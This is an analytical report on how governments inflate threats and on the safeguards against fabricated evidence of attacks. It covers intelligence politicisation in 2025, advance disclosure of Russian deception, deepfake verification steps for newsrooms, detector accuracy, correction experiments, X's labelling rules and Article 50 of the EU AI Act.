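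In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more creatively when a member sincerely disagreed than when one had been told to play devil's advocate. A language model told to object is more like the devil's advocate. It might still find a missing document, but nobody seems to have tested whether its objections change analysts' minds.

There is little controlled evidence on dissent channels, which let staff object without going through their managers. Dissenters don't always favour restraint. In 2016, for example, 51 American diplomats used the State Department's channel to urge military strikes on the Syrian government.

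### Venezuela and Iran, 2025

Two disputes in 2025 tested the American safeguards against political pressure. In March President Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport Venezuelans, saying that the gang Tren de Aragua was invading the United States at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, concluded in a memo of 7 April that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed, because it thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members travel there.

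The memo followed the standards by stating a likelihood, giving its reasons and recording the FBI's view. According to emails later published by the *New York Times*, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for the document to be rewritten while the agencies were working on it, so that it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". The main judgment remained in the final memo.

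The government released the memo in early May after a freedom of information request. About a week later Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Critics in Congress thought the two had lost their jobs for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. In September, announcing a deadly strike on a boat, Trump again said Maduro controlled the gang. Repeating a claim that one's own experts have rejected is one of the signs of deliberate selling, although Trump may simply not have believed them.

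Analysts can complain confidentially about politicisation to an ombuds at ODNI. But the ombuds works inside the director's own office, and analysts at other agencies normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds might settle a dispute with a middle manager, but is unlikely to protect anyone from the director.

Gabbard told Congress in March 2025 that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon, though its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without one. In June, days before American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Trump said he didn't care what Gabbard had said and that Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce one within weeks to months if it decided to. Both of her statements could be true, because the first was about whether Iran was building a weapon and the second was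 about how quickly it could, but the second sounded far more urgent.

After the bombing, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, made a preliminary, low-confidence judgment that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. When this leaked, Trump insisted that the sites were "obliterated", and the CIA's director cited new intelligence that some would take years to rebuild. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the DIA's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence and did not publicly link the dismissal to the assessment.

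If that was pressure, it favoured a smaller estimate of the remaining threat. Analysts who think an unwelcome finding could get them fired may adjust their findings to suit whatever the leadership wants at the time. AI played no known part in either dispute. A language model has no career to protect, but an official could change its instructions or replace it more quietly than Gabbard could replace Collins.

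### When leaders mislead on purpose

Benjamin Friedman argues that leaders exaggerate threats deliberately, which is a serious objection to all these procedures. If he is right, better standards fix honest mistakes but not the main cause of threat inflation. A leader who wants a war can ignore a careful estimate, quote only the alarming half of it or dismiss the people who wrote it. The Venezuelan case fits Friedman's argument well.

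One safeguard is to give legislators the full intelligence estimate before they vote. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate on Iraq in October 2002, including its dissents, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, did read it and voted against the war. Giving legislators the estimate would work better if the dissents were on the first page.

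Independent inspectors can help if the leader can't easily remove them. In 2020 Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint against the president. Inspectors can also be right and have no effect, as happened with the UN's inspectors in Iraq.

When a government publishes its intelligence agencies' doubts and dissents, the public can compare them with politicians' speeches. Before the House of Commons voted on air strikes against Syria in August 2013, the British government published a letter from the chairman of its Joint Intelligence Committee. He wrote that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to have carried out a chemical attack. He added that the committee had high confidence in all its assessments except the one about why Syria had attacked on that scale at that time, so MPs could see where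 the evidence was weakest.

A government set on war has little reason to publish such a letter voluntarily. A legislature could make publication automatic by refusing to vote on the use of force until it receives an unclassified summary that includes every major dissent. This rule wouldn't stop a president who acts without a vote, as Trump did against Iran in 2026.

### Announcing an enemy's deception in advance

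Governments can also use intelligence to expose other countries' false claims. One method is advance disclosure, in which a government publishes what it knows about an adversary's planned deception before it happens. On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American officials said that Russia was planning to make a graphic fake video as a pretext for invading. The video would show the aftermath of an invented Ukrainian attack, with corpses, actors playing mourners and military equipment made to look Ukrainian.

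The officials released this description but no footage, documents or intercepted messages. They said they had to protect their sources. A deputy national security adviser acknowledged that Russia might not go through with the plan. When the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked for the evidence, the State Department spokesman, Ned Price, replied that he had just presented declassified information. Lee objected that a statement by an official was not evidence.

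No video fully matching the description appeared, but Russian-backed separatists published several crude fakes later that month. The investigative group Bellingcat examined footage of one supposed Ukrainian bombing and reported that a victim's skull had cuts like those made in an autopsy, which suggests that someone had placed a corpse at the scene. These fakes make the American warning more believable, but they don't confirm the particular plan.

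The missing video could mean that the warning worked or that Russia never had such a plan. If a reader initially thinks the plan was equally likely to be real or not, and publicity would stop a real plan 80 per cent of the time, the absence of a video lowers the chance that the plan was real only from 50 to 44 per cent. A government can therefore claim success whether or not the fake appears.

Some later American warnings rested on weaker evidence. In April 2022 NBC News reported that officials had publicly suggested Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons in Ukraine, although three officials said there was no evidence that it had brought any near the country. They had released the information to deter Russia from using them. If the warning implied more certainty than the intelligence supported, it was threat inflation under the definition used here, despite that aim.

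Advance disclosure can also discredit real evidence. If Ukrainian forces had killed civilians that February, genuine footage might have looked much like the fake Washington had predicted.

A government could reduce these risks by stating how confident it is and by what date it expects the deception. It could show the underlying evidence to legislators from more than one party. It should also keep a public list of its warnings and their outcomes, including warnings of events that did not happen. The February 2022 warnings of an invasion were right, and people who remember that may trust the next warning more than its evidence justifies.

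### Limits on governments' own deepfakes

Democracies have also considered making deepfakes. In 2024 The Intercept reported that American special operations forces wanted technology to create convincing online personas, with photographs and video. US law prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, but a fake aimed at foreigners can reach Americans within minutes.

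Byman, Gao and colleagues propose that governments create a "Deepfakes Equities Process", modelled on the one American agencies use to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret for spying. Officials from several departments would weigh what a deepfake could achieve against who might see it, whom it might harm and whether anyone could trace it to its source. Diplomats might well object to a fake that the military wanted, but all the officials would work for the same president, and the public would probably never learn what they had approved.

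The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The published text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention deepfakes. It bars agencies from using AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't bar them from using AI to deceive foreign audiences.

A narrow ban might be easier to agree on than a general one. Governments could promise never to fabricate evidence of an attack, an atrocity or a weapons programme, and let legislators and inspectors check. Armies could still use fakes to mislead enemy commanders about where their troops were, which the laws of war generally allow. The ban wouldn't cover Israel's 2025 advertisements depicting Europe as a wasteland, since they weren't presented as evidence.

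## Safeguards in newsrooms and on platforms

Even if governments promised never to fabricate evidence of an attack, editors would still receive clips from people not bound by that promise. Editors usually have a few hours to decide how to handle a clip and no access to secret intelligence, but most of the useful checks need only a web browser and a telephone.

### Checking a clip offered as proof of an attack

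Before anything else, a newsroom should save the clip, the address of the post and the time, because posts often disappear. It can then work through five steps, roughly in order of how much they reveal for the effort:

| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest copy | That the clip is older than the supposed attack, which settles the matter | That a clip with no earlier copy is new |
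| Establish the place and time | That buildings, signs, shadows and weather fit the claim | Who fired, or whether someone added an explosion to a real street |
| Seek independent footage or satellite images | That something happened there, whatever the clip shows | Who did it or, usually, how many people died |
| Inspect the provenance record | Which device or program signed the file, and whether anyone has changed it since | That the scene was not staged, or that the caption is true |
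| Run detection software | A reason to look harder | That the clip is genuine, or that it is fake |

To find the earliest copy of a clip, an editor searches for several still frames from it in more than one image search engine. Search engines miss copies in private messages and some that are cropped or mirrored, so the editor should also ask whoever posted the clip for the original file and anything else they filmed that day. The editor can also ask where they were standing, which someone who really saw an explosion can usually say.

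Satellite images are useful because the people on the ground don't control them, but forgers have learned to imitate them. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes a post by the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, that used AI-generated satellite images to claim an Iranian drone had destroyed an American radar in Qatar. The post got almost a million views. Editors should therefore get satellite images, with their dates and coordinates, from the satellite company rather than from a post. That was harder during the 2026 war because commercial satellite companies restricted their images of the Middle East. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said the restrictions were significantly delaying verification.

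A provenance record is data attached to a file that describes its origin and any edits. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes a pixel without signing again, the code no longer matches the file. The signature is only as trustworthy as the device that produces it. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a user showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera that works correctly will still sign a staged photograph, such as one of actors pretending to be dead.

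Most clips have no provenance record, and the lack of one is almost no help in judging whether a clip is real. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that most phones don't sign pictures, most AI models don't add records and most platforms don't display them, so provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the Iran war. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with an intact record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial, and it put that notice in the video's description.

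Google's watermarking tool, SynthID, hides a signal in the picture or sound itself, and the signal survives some of the copying that strips a record away. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google has worked with on transparency. A watermark is strong evidence that someone used AI on the file, though they may only have sharpened a real photograph. A file with no detectable watermark may still be AI-generated, because a forger can choose a model that doesn't add one.

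### How good the detectors are

Detection programs look for statistical traces that AI leaves in pictures or sound. They do well on fakes like those in their training data and much worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues (2025), tested detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. On the standard measure of performance, freely available detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than they had on older test sets. The best commercial programs correctly classified about 89 per cent of audio recordings, 82 per cent of images and 78 per cent of videos.

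If the video program errs equally in both directions, it will wrongly flag 22 of every 100 genuine videos. The chance that a flagged video is fake also depends on how common fakes are, and the same base-rate problem affects software that flags attack preparations. Forgery tools and detectors have both changed since 2024, so editors should ask vendors for results on recent fakes that a social media app has compressed.

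Fact-checkers get more from detectors by using several and testing sound and pictures separately. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, BOOM took the audio from suspicious videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and two of his ministers and ran it through several programs on Deepfake-o-meter, a free service from the University at Buffalo. According to the Reuters Institute, BOOM then published its method, which let readers judge it as well as the verdict.

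General chatbots are unreliable at detecting AI-generated videos. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested three of them on videos made with OpenAI's Sora, after removing the visible watermark. In results published in January 2026, the chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated between 78 and 95 per cent of the time.

Looking for visible mistakes is no better. A strange hand is a reason to start checking footage, but it doesn't prove the footage is fake. In *Missiles That Never Flew*, a student article from Vanderbilt Law School, Sokhal repeats experts' advice to look for extra fingers and to trust the feeling that something is staged. This may have worked on early fakes, but it has also led people to reject real footage, such as the video in which Benjamin Netanyahu seemed to have six fingers. Alimardani says people dismissed authentic images of the Minab school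 strike because the lighting looked "too good".

### The explosion that was not in Karachi

The supposed Indian attack on Karachi's port in May 2025 shows how the steps work together. One popular video offered as proof was footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia.

The earliest copy was enough to rule out the video as footage of the fighting between India and Pakistan. The crash it showed happened on 31 January 2025, more than three months before the fighting began, and news organisations around the world had shown footage of it. Identifying the location would also have ruled the video out, since doorbell and dashboard cameras had recorded the fireball from several angles.

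A false clip doesn't show that an attack never happened, because people also attach old footage to real events. To establish whether the port of Karachi had been hit, an editor needed separate evidence from the city, such as a call to a shipping agent or a recent picture of the docks. The port's own X account reported damage, but the port blamed a hacker for the post, so even an official confirmation needed a phone call. On 11 May an Indian admiral said that the navy had been ready to strike targets including Karachi, but he did not say that it had done so.

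The technical tools would not have helped, because a viewer on X had no provenance record to inspect and a perfect AI detector would have correctly classified the video as genuine. An editor who started with the detector, as many now might, could have taken that result as enough reason to broadcast the video.

The same first step, looking for an earlier version of the footage, exposed the deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman, whose maker had reused a press conference from the previous December. It won't work on a video generated entirely by AI, because no earlier version exists. For those videos, checking the location and looking for independent footage matter most. A large explosion in a city should be recorded on many phones, and a forger would have to make the windows, smoke and shadows match in all the recordings.

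### Publish, hold or publish with doubt

An editor can publish a clip once its place and time are established and someone unconnected with its source has confirmed the event. It is better to hold a clip that nobody else can confirm, particularly if it would strengthen demands for retaliation. The drawback of waiting is that people already watching the clip elsewhere will hear nothing from anyone who has checked it.

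Publishing with stated doubt is sensible when a clip is already widespread or might warn people of real danger. The doubt has to be specific. "We could not independently verify this video" doesn't tell a viewer whether the newsroom checked for five minutes or five hours. For the invented port of Sella, a useful caption might read:

> This video appeared on Telegram at 21:40. It shows the north gate of Sella's port. We have found no earlier copy, but we don't know when it was filmed or what caused the fire. Norland denies attacking the port.

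Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the investigative outlet Indicator Media, recommends this kind of openness to journalists who can't reach a place themselves. BOOM also publishes what it has established before the whole story is finished. A newsroom that does this should distinguish "unverified" from "fake", since calling something fake too early can help someone deny a real attack.

Sam Dubberley, who runs digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, says that deepfakes have slowed investigators' work but haven't changed how they do it. Groups that preserve footage for possible trials now have to show that it wasn't made with AI, as well as where and when it was filmed.

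### Applying the same checks to officials

A recording of a minister making a false claim passes every test in the table because the recording is genuine, so the newsroom has to check the claim itself.

*Fog of War* (Scherling, 2026) examined 37 mainstream news articles about three stories that supported a case for force: that Russia had paid the Taliban to kill American soldiers, that Muammar Gaddafi had supplied his troops with Viagra for mass rape, and that Hamas had beheaded babies. The articles relied heavily on anonymous officials and on witnesses who had a stake in the conflict. Outlets recycled one another's reports and gave much less attention to later debunkings than to the original claims. Scherling chose three notorious cases, so the study can't show how often such reporting occurs. The cases also differ, since American intelligence agencies had only low to moderate confidence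 in the story about Russian payments, which makes it unproven but not necessarily invented.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden said he had seen confirmed pictures of terrorists beheading children. When reporters asked the White House about it, officials said within hours that neither he nor they had seen such pictures or independently confirmed the reports. By then, many people had already heard the president's claim.

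A newsroom can turn this into a few rules:

- Name the official. If officials won't give their names, say why, and don't grant anonymity to someone who is only repeating the government's public position.
- Ask what the evidence is, whether the government will release it and who outside the government has seen it. Report a refusal.
- Put the claim in the official's mouth. "The ministry says Norland fired first" is accurate when "Norland fired first" may not be.
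- Look for dissent among legislators, inspectors, allies and the agencies themselves, and put it near the top of the story.
- Correct an error where it first appeared, with the same prominence.

Newsrooms can sometimes test an official claim directly. In February 2019 India said it had killed about 300 militants by bombing a training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan. Reuters obtained satellite images taken days later and found the buildings still standing, with no visible holes in the roofs and no blown-out walls. According to the Reuters Institute, the camp looked almost identical in an image from April 2018. The newer picture showed details down to about 72 centimetres, so a bomb designed to pierce a roof could have left a hole too small to see. The images were therefore strong evidence that the camp had not been destroyed, but weaker evidence about whether anyone inside had died.

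Newsrooms do worst at corrections. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* put the story about Iraq's aluminium tubes on its front page. In May 2004 the paper admitted, in an editors' note on page A10, that its prewar coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been. After the fighting in May 2025, Indian television channels offered very little apology or retraction for reports that India had invaded Pakistan. Jency Jacob, who edits BOOM, suspects that anchors now read out what reaches their own phones without it going through a news desk. Requiring a second person to approve anything before it airs would delay it by a few minutes.

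A correction with equal prominence would run in the same programme at the same hour, and on every account that carried the mistake. The correction wouldn't reach everyone who heard the mistake, but broadcasters would have more to lose from airing a false alarm.

### Whether corrections reduce support for violence

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on mob violence. For *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024) interviewed 1,800 Hindus in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and 1,500 people in Pakistan's Punjab province in late 2022. Each person heard three short newscasts about a mob that had attacked someone because of a rumour, for example that a Muslim man had kidnapped a Hindu woman or that someone had burned a Quran. In some newscasts, chosen at random, the presenter added that journalists from several channels had investigated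 the rumour and found it baseless.

The correction cut support for the mob by 8 to 10 per cent in India and 17 to 19 per cent in Pakistan. More people also wanted the attackers punished. People who distrusted the minority responded about as much as those who didn't, although the researchers had expected the distrustful group to resist the correction.

One exception was a rumour about a Muslim transporting cow meat. When Indians learned that it was false, fewer believed it, but their support for the mob didn't fall. Cow protection is a central political cause in northern India, and people may have approved of the violence for reasons that had little to do with the particular victim. Support for war with an old enemy could similarly persist after a false claim is corrected. Fact-checks of pro-Russian claims about Ukraine also reduced false beliefs without changing which side people supported.

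The correction in the experiment was also unusually strong. It described a month-long investigation by several well-known channels, which interviewed police, neighbours and eyewitnesses. An investigation that long, begun when India and Pakistan started fighting in May 2025, would have ended weeks after they stopped. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the newscast, and they asked about mob violence rather than military action. The experiment is good evidence that support for violence can depend on a factual belief, but a newsroom in a crisis would have to rely on a faster and weaker correction.

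### Warnings about chatbots

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a warning can protect people from an AI's arguments. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of the belief over three rounds. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and some of those also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

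Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the stronger warning, so the warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent (plausible range 16 to 40). It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 per cent. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring the chatbot.

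The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28 per cent, because everyone in the study began with at least moderate agreement, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. If such changes account for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.0, or about a third.

The chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect despite the warning. More worryingly, the warning helped people keep a mistaken belief, because the chatbot had been instructed to tell the truth. A warning about bias lowers trust in a source whether or not the source is right, so a government that wanted a war could use such a warning against a chatbot that accurately explained the weaknesses in the government's case.

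### Labels on AI content

Readers tend to treat a "made with AI" label as a mild warning that a message is false, although the label only describes how the message was produced. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) labelled headlines as AI-generated in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and want to share it less, even when the headline was true or a human had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

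Labels seem to have less effect on how people respond to a full argument than to a headline. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, which moved their views by about 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written it made no significant difference, although nearly all of them believed the label. Perhaps readers judge a headline mostly by its source because it doesn't give them reasons to consider, as an argument does. The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison suggests that people resist an AI when they think it serves the other side, not merely because it is an AI.

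Fake videos can also influence viewers who have been told they are fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and told some beforehand that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on it when they judged whether the person was guilty, including some who had believed the warning. A small "AI" label on footage of a fake atrocity might work no better, though nobody seems to have tested how such a label affects support for military force.

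### What the remedies cost

In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that common ways of countering misinformation, including fact-checks and tips for spotting falsehoods, made people more sceptical of true stories as well as false ones. During a war, that scepticism makes it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend").

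Governments can also copy the fact-checking format. In Russia, television programmes and a network of channels called War on Fakes imitate fact-checkers and label reports of Russian attacks on civilians as fabrications. In an experiment with 2,949 Russians in the autumn of 2023, researchers showed all participants a realistic post about either a missile strike in Ukraine or inflation, written from a pro-government or opposition viewpoint. Some participants then saw a second post that debunked the first from the opposite viewpoint, with links, pictures and the word "fake".

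Debunking lowered the credibility of the original story whichever side did it. The pro-government debunking of the missile story had the largest effect, lowering credibility by 0.47 points from ratings that averaged about 2.5 out of 4. The other debunkings lowered it by 0.16 to 0.24 points. The debunkings did not measurably reduce trust in the media overall, but they made critics of President Vladimir Putin more likely to say that the war was too complicated to blame on anyone. They did not have this effect on his supporters.

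The researchers can't be sure why, but one explanation is that criticising a war is dangerous in Russia, and contradictory claims give people a respectable reason to stay silent. If so, a government can keep its critics quiet without convincing them that its version of an attack is true.

Others can copy fact-checkers' style, so fact-checkers can publish material that is harder to fake, such as the original file, the coordinates and a method that readers can repeat. They can also confirm genuine footage as prominently as they expose fake footage, because announcing only fakes teaches the audience that most footage is fake.

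### What platforms do

On 3 March 2026, four days into the war with Iran, X changed its rules on AI war videos. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) reports that creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage* (2026) reports that X said it might identify such posts through AI metadata or user-written corrections called Community Notes.

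X's rule addresses people who invent attacks for money, but it doesn't cover most other fakes. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) points out that accounts can still share the videos. The rule doesn't apply to anyone outside the payment scheme. As announced, it also covers only AI videos, so it would have missed the three most-viewed false posts in the monitoring reports from May 2025: an AI still image of a ruined stadium, the plane crash in Philadelphia and a montage from a video game. The Pakistani government posted the montage, and a government that wants a war doesn't post fakes to earn advertising revenue from X.

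Volunteers on X can propose Community Notes under misleading posts, including those by governments. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In 2022 the White House deleted a post about pensions after users added a note. Notes need public sources, so volunteers could have corrected the claim about Karachi's port, but they could not have cited the classified dissents on Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002.

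Notes also tend to appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 40,078 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. Once a note appeared, it reduced later reposts by about 46 per cent and views by about 14 per cent. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12 per cent and views by about 6 per cent, because most of the spreading had happened before the note appeared. Many posts never get a note. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate found notes on 73 of the 437 misleading posts in its sample from May 2025. Agreement between opposing groups may also be hardest to reach when the groups are at war.

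Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States in 2025 and replaced them with user-written notes. As Sokhal explains, a 1996 US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so these measures are mostly voluntary.

### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

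Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two main duties. Companies that supply AI generators must mark what their systems produce in a form that software can detect. For systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, this duty applies only from 2 December 2026. Organisations that publish a deepfake must also tell viewers clearly that it is artificial, no later than when they first see it, and can't rely on the hidden mark to do so. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a maximum fine of 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

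The law's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one. It includes convincing AI images of places, objects and events as well as people, and the event only has to be plausible. It would therefore cover an AI video of a missile launch that never happened, but not a miscaptioned video of a real launch.

Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media is exempt from the duty, but anyone who regularly earns money this way is not. The duty therefore probably covers many of the creators whom X pays for war videos, at least when they publish in the EU. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, but not xAI, which makes Grok. The legal duties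 apply to companies whether or not they sign.

Public authorities also have to label deepfakes under the EU AI Act. A European interior ministry that posted an AI video of an invented riot would be breaking the law if it didn't disclose that the video was AI-generated. But the act exempts purely military and national security uses, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A defence ministry would probably claim the exemption for a fake video of an attack, and a court might not rule on the claim until long after the crisis. Each member state also decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies.

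A government can avoid labelling text even more easily. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label only if nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial responsibility for it. An official could ask a model for a speech about an imaginary missile programme, check it, approve it and publish it without a label. The law isn't meant to prevent false speeches, whether a person or a model writes them.

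Laws that let governments remove false claims could also be used to suppress accurate reports. During the fighting in May 2025, India ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, and X complied. The news site The Wire was inaccessible for about a day, until it removed a story in which Pakistan said it had destroyed one of India's French-built jets. Three weeks later, India's most senior military officer acknowledged that the country had lost aircraft in the fighting, though he didn't say how many or of what type.
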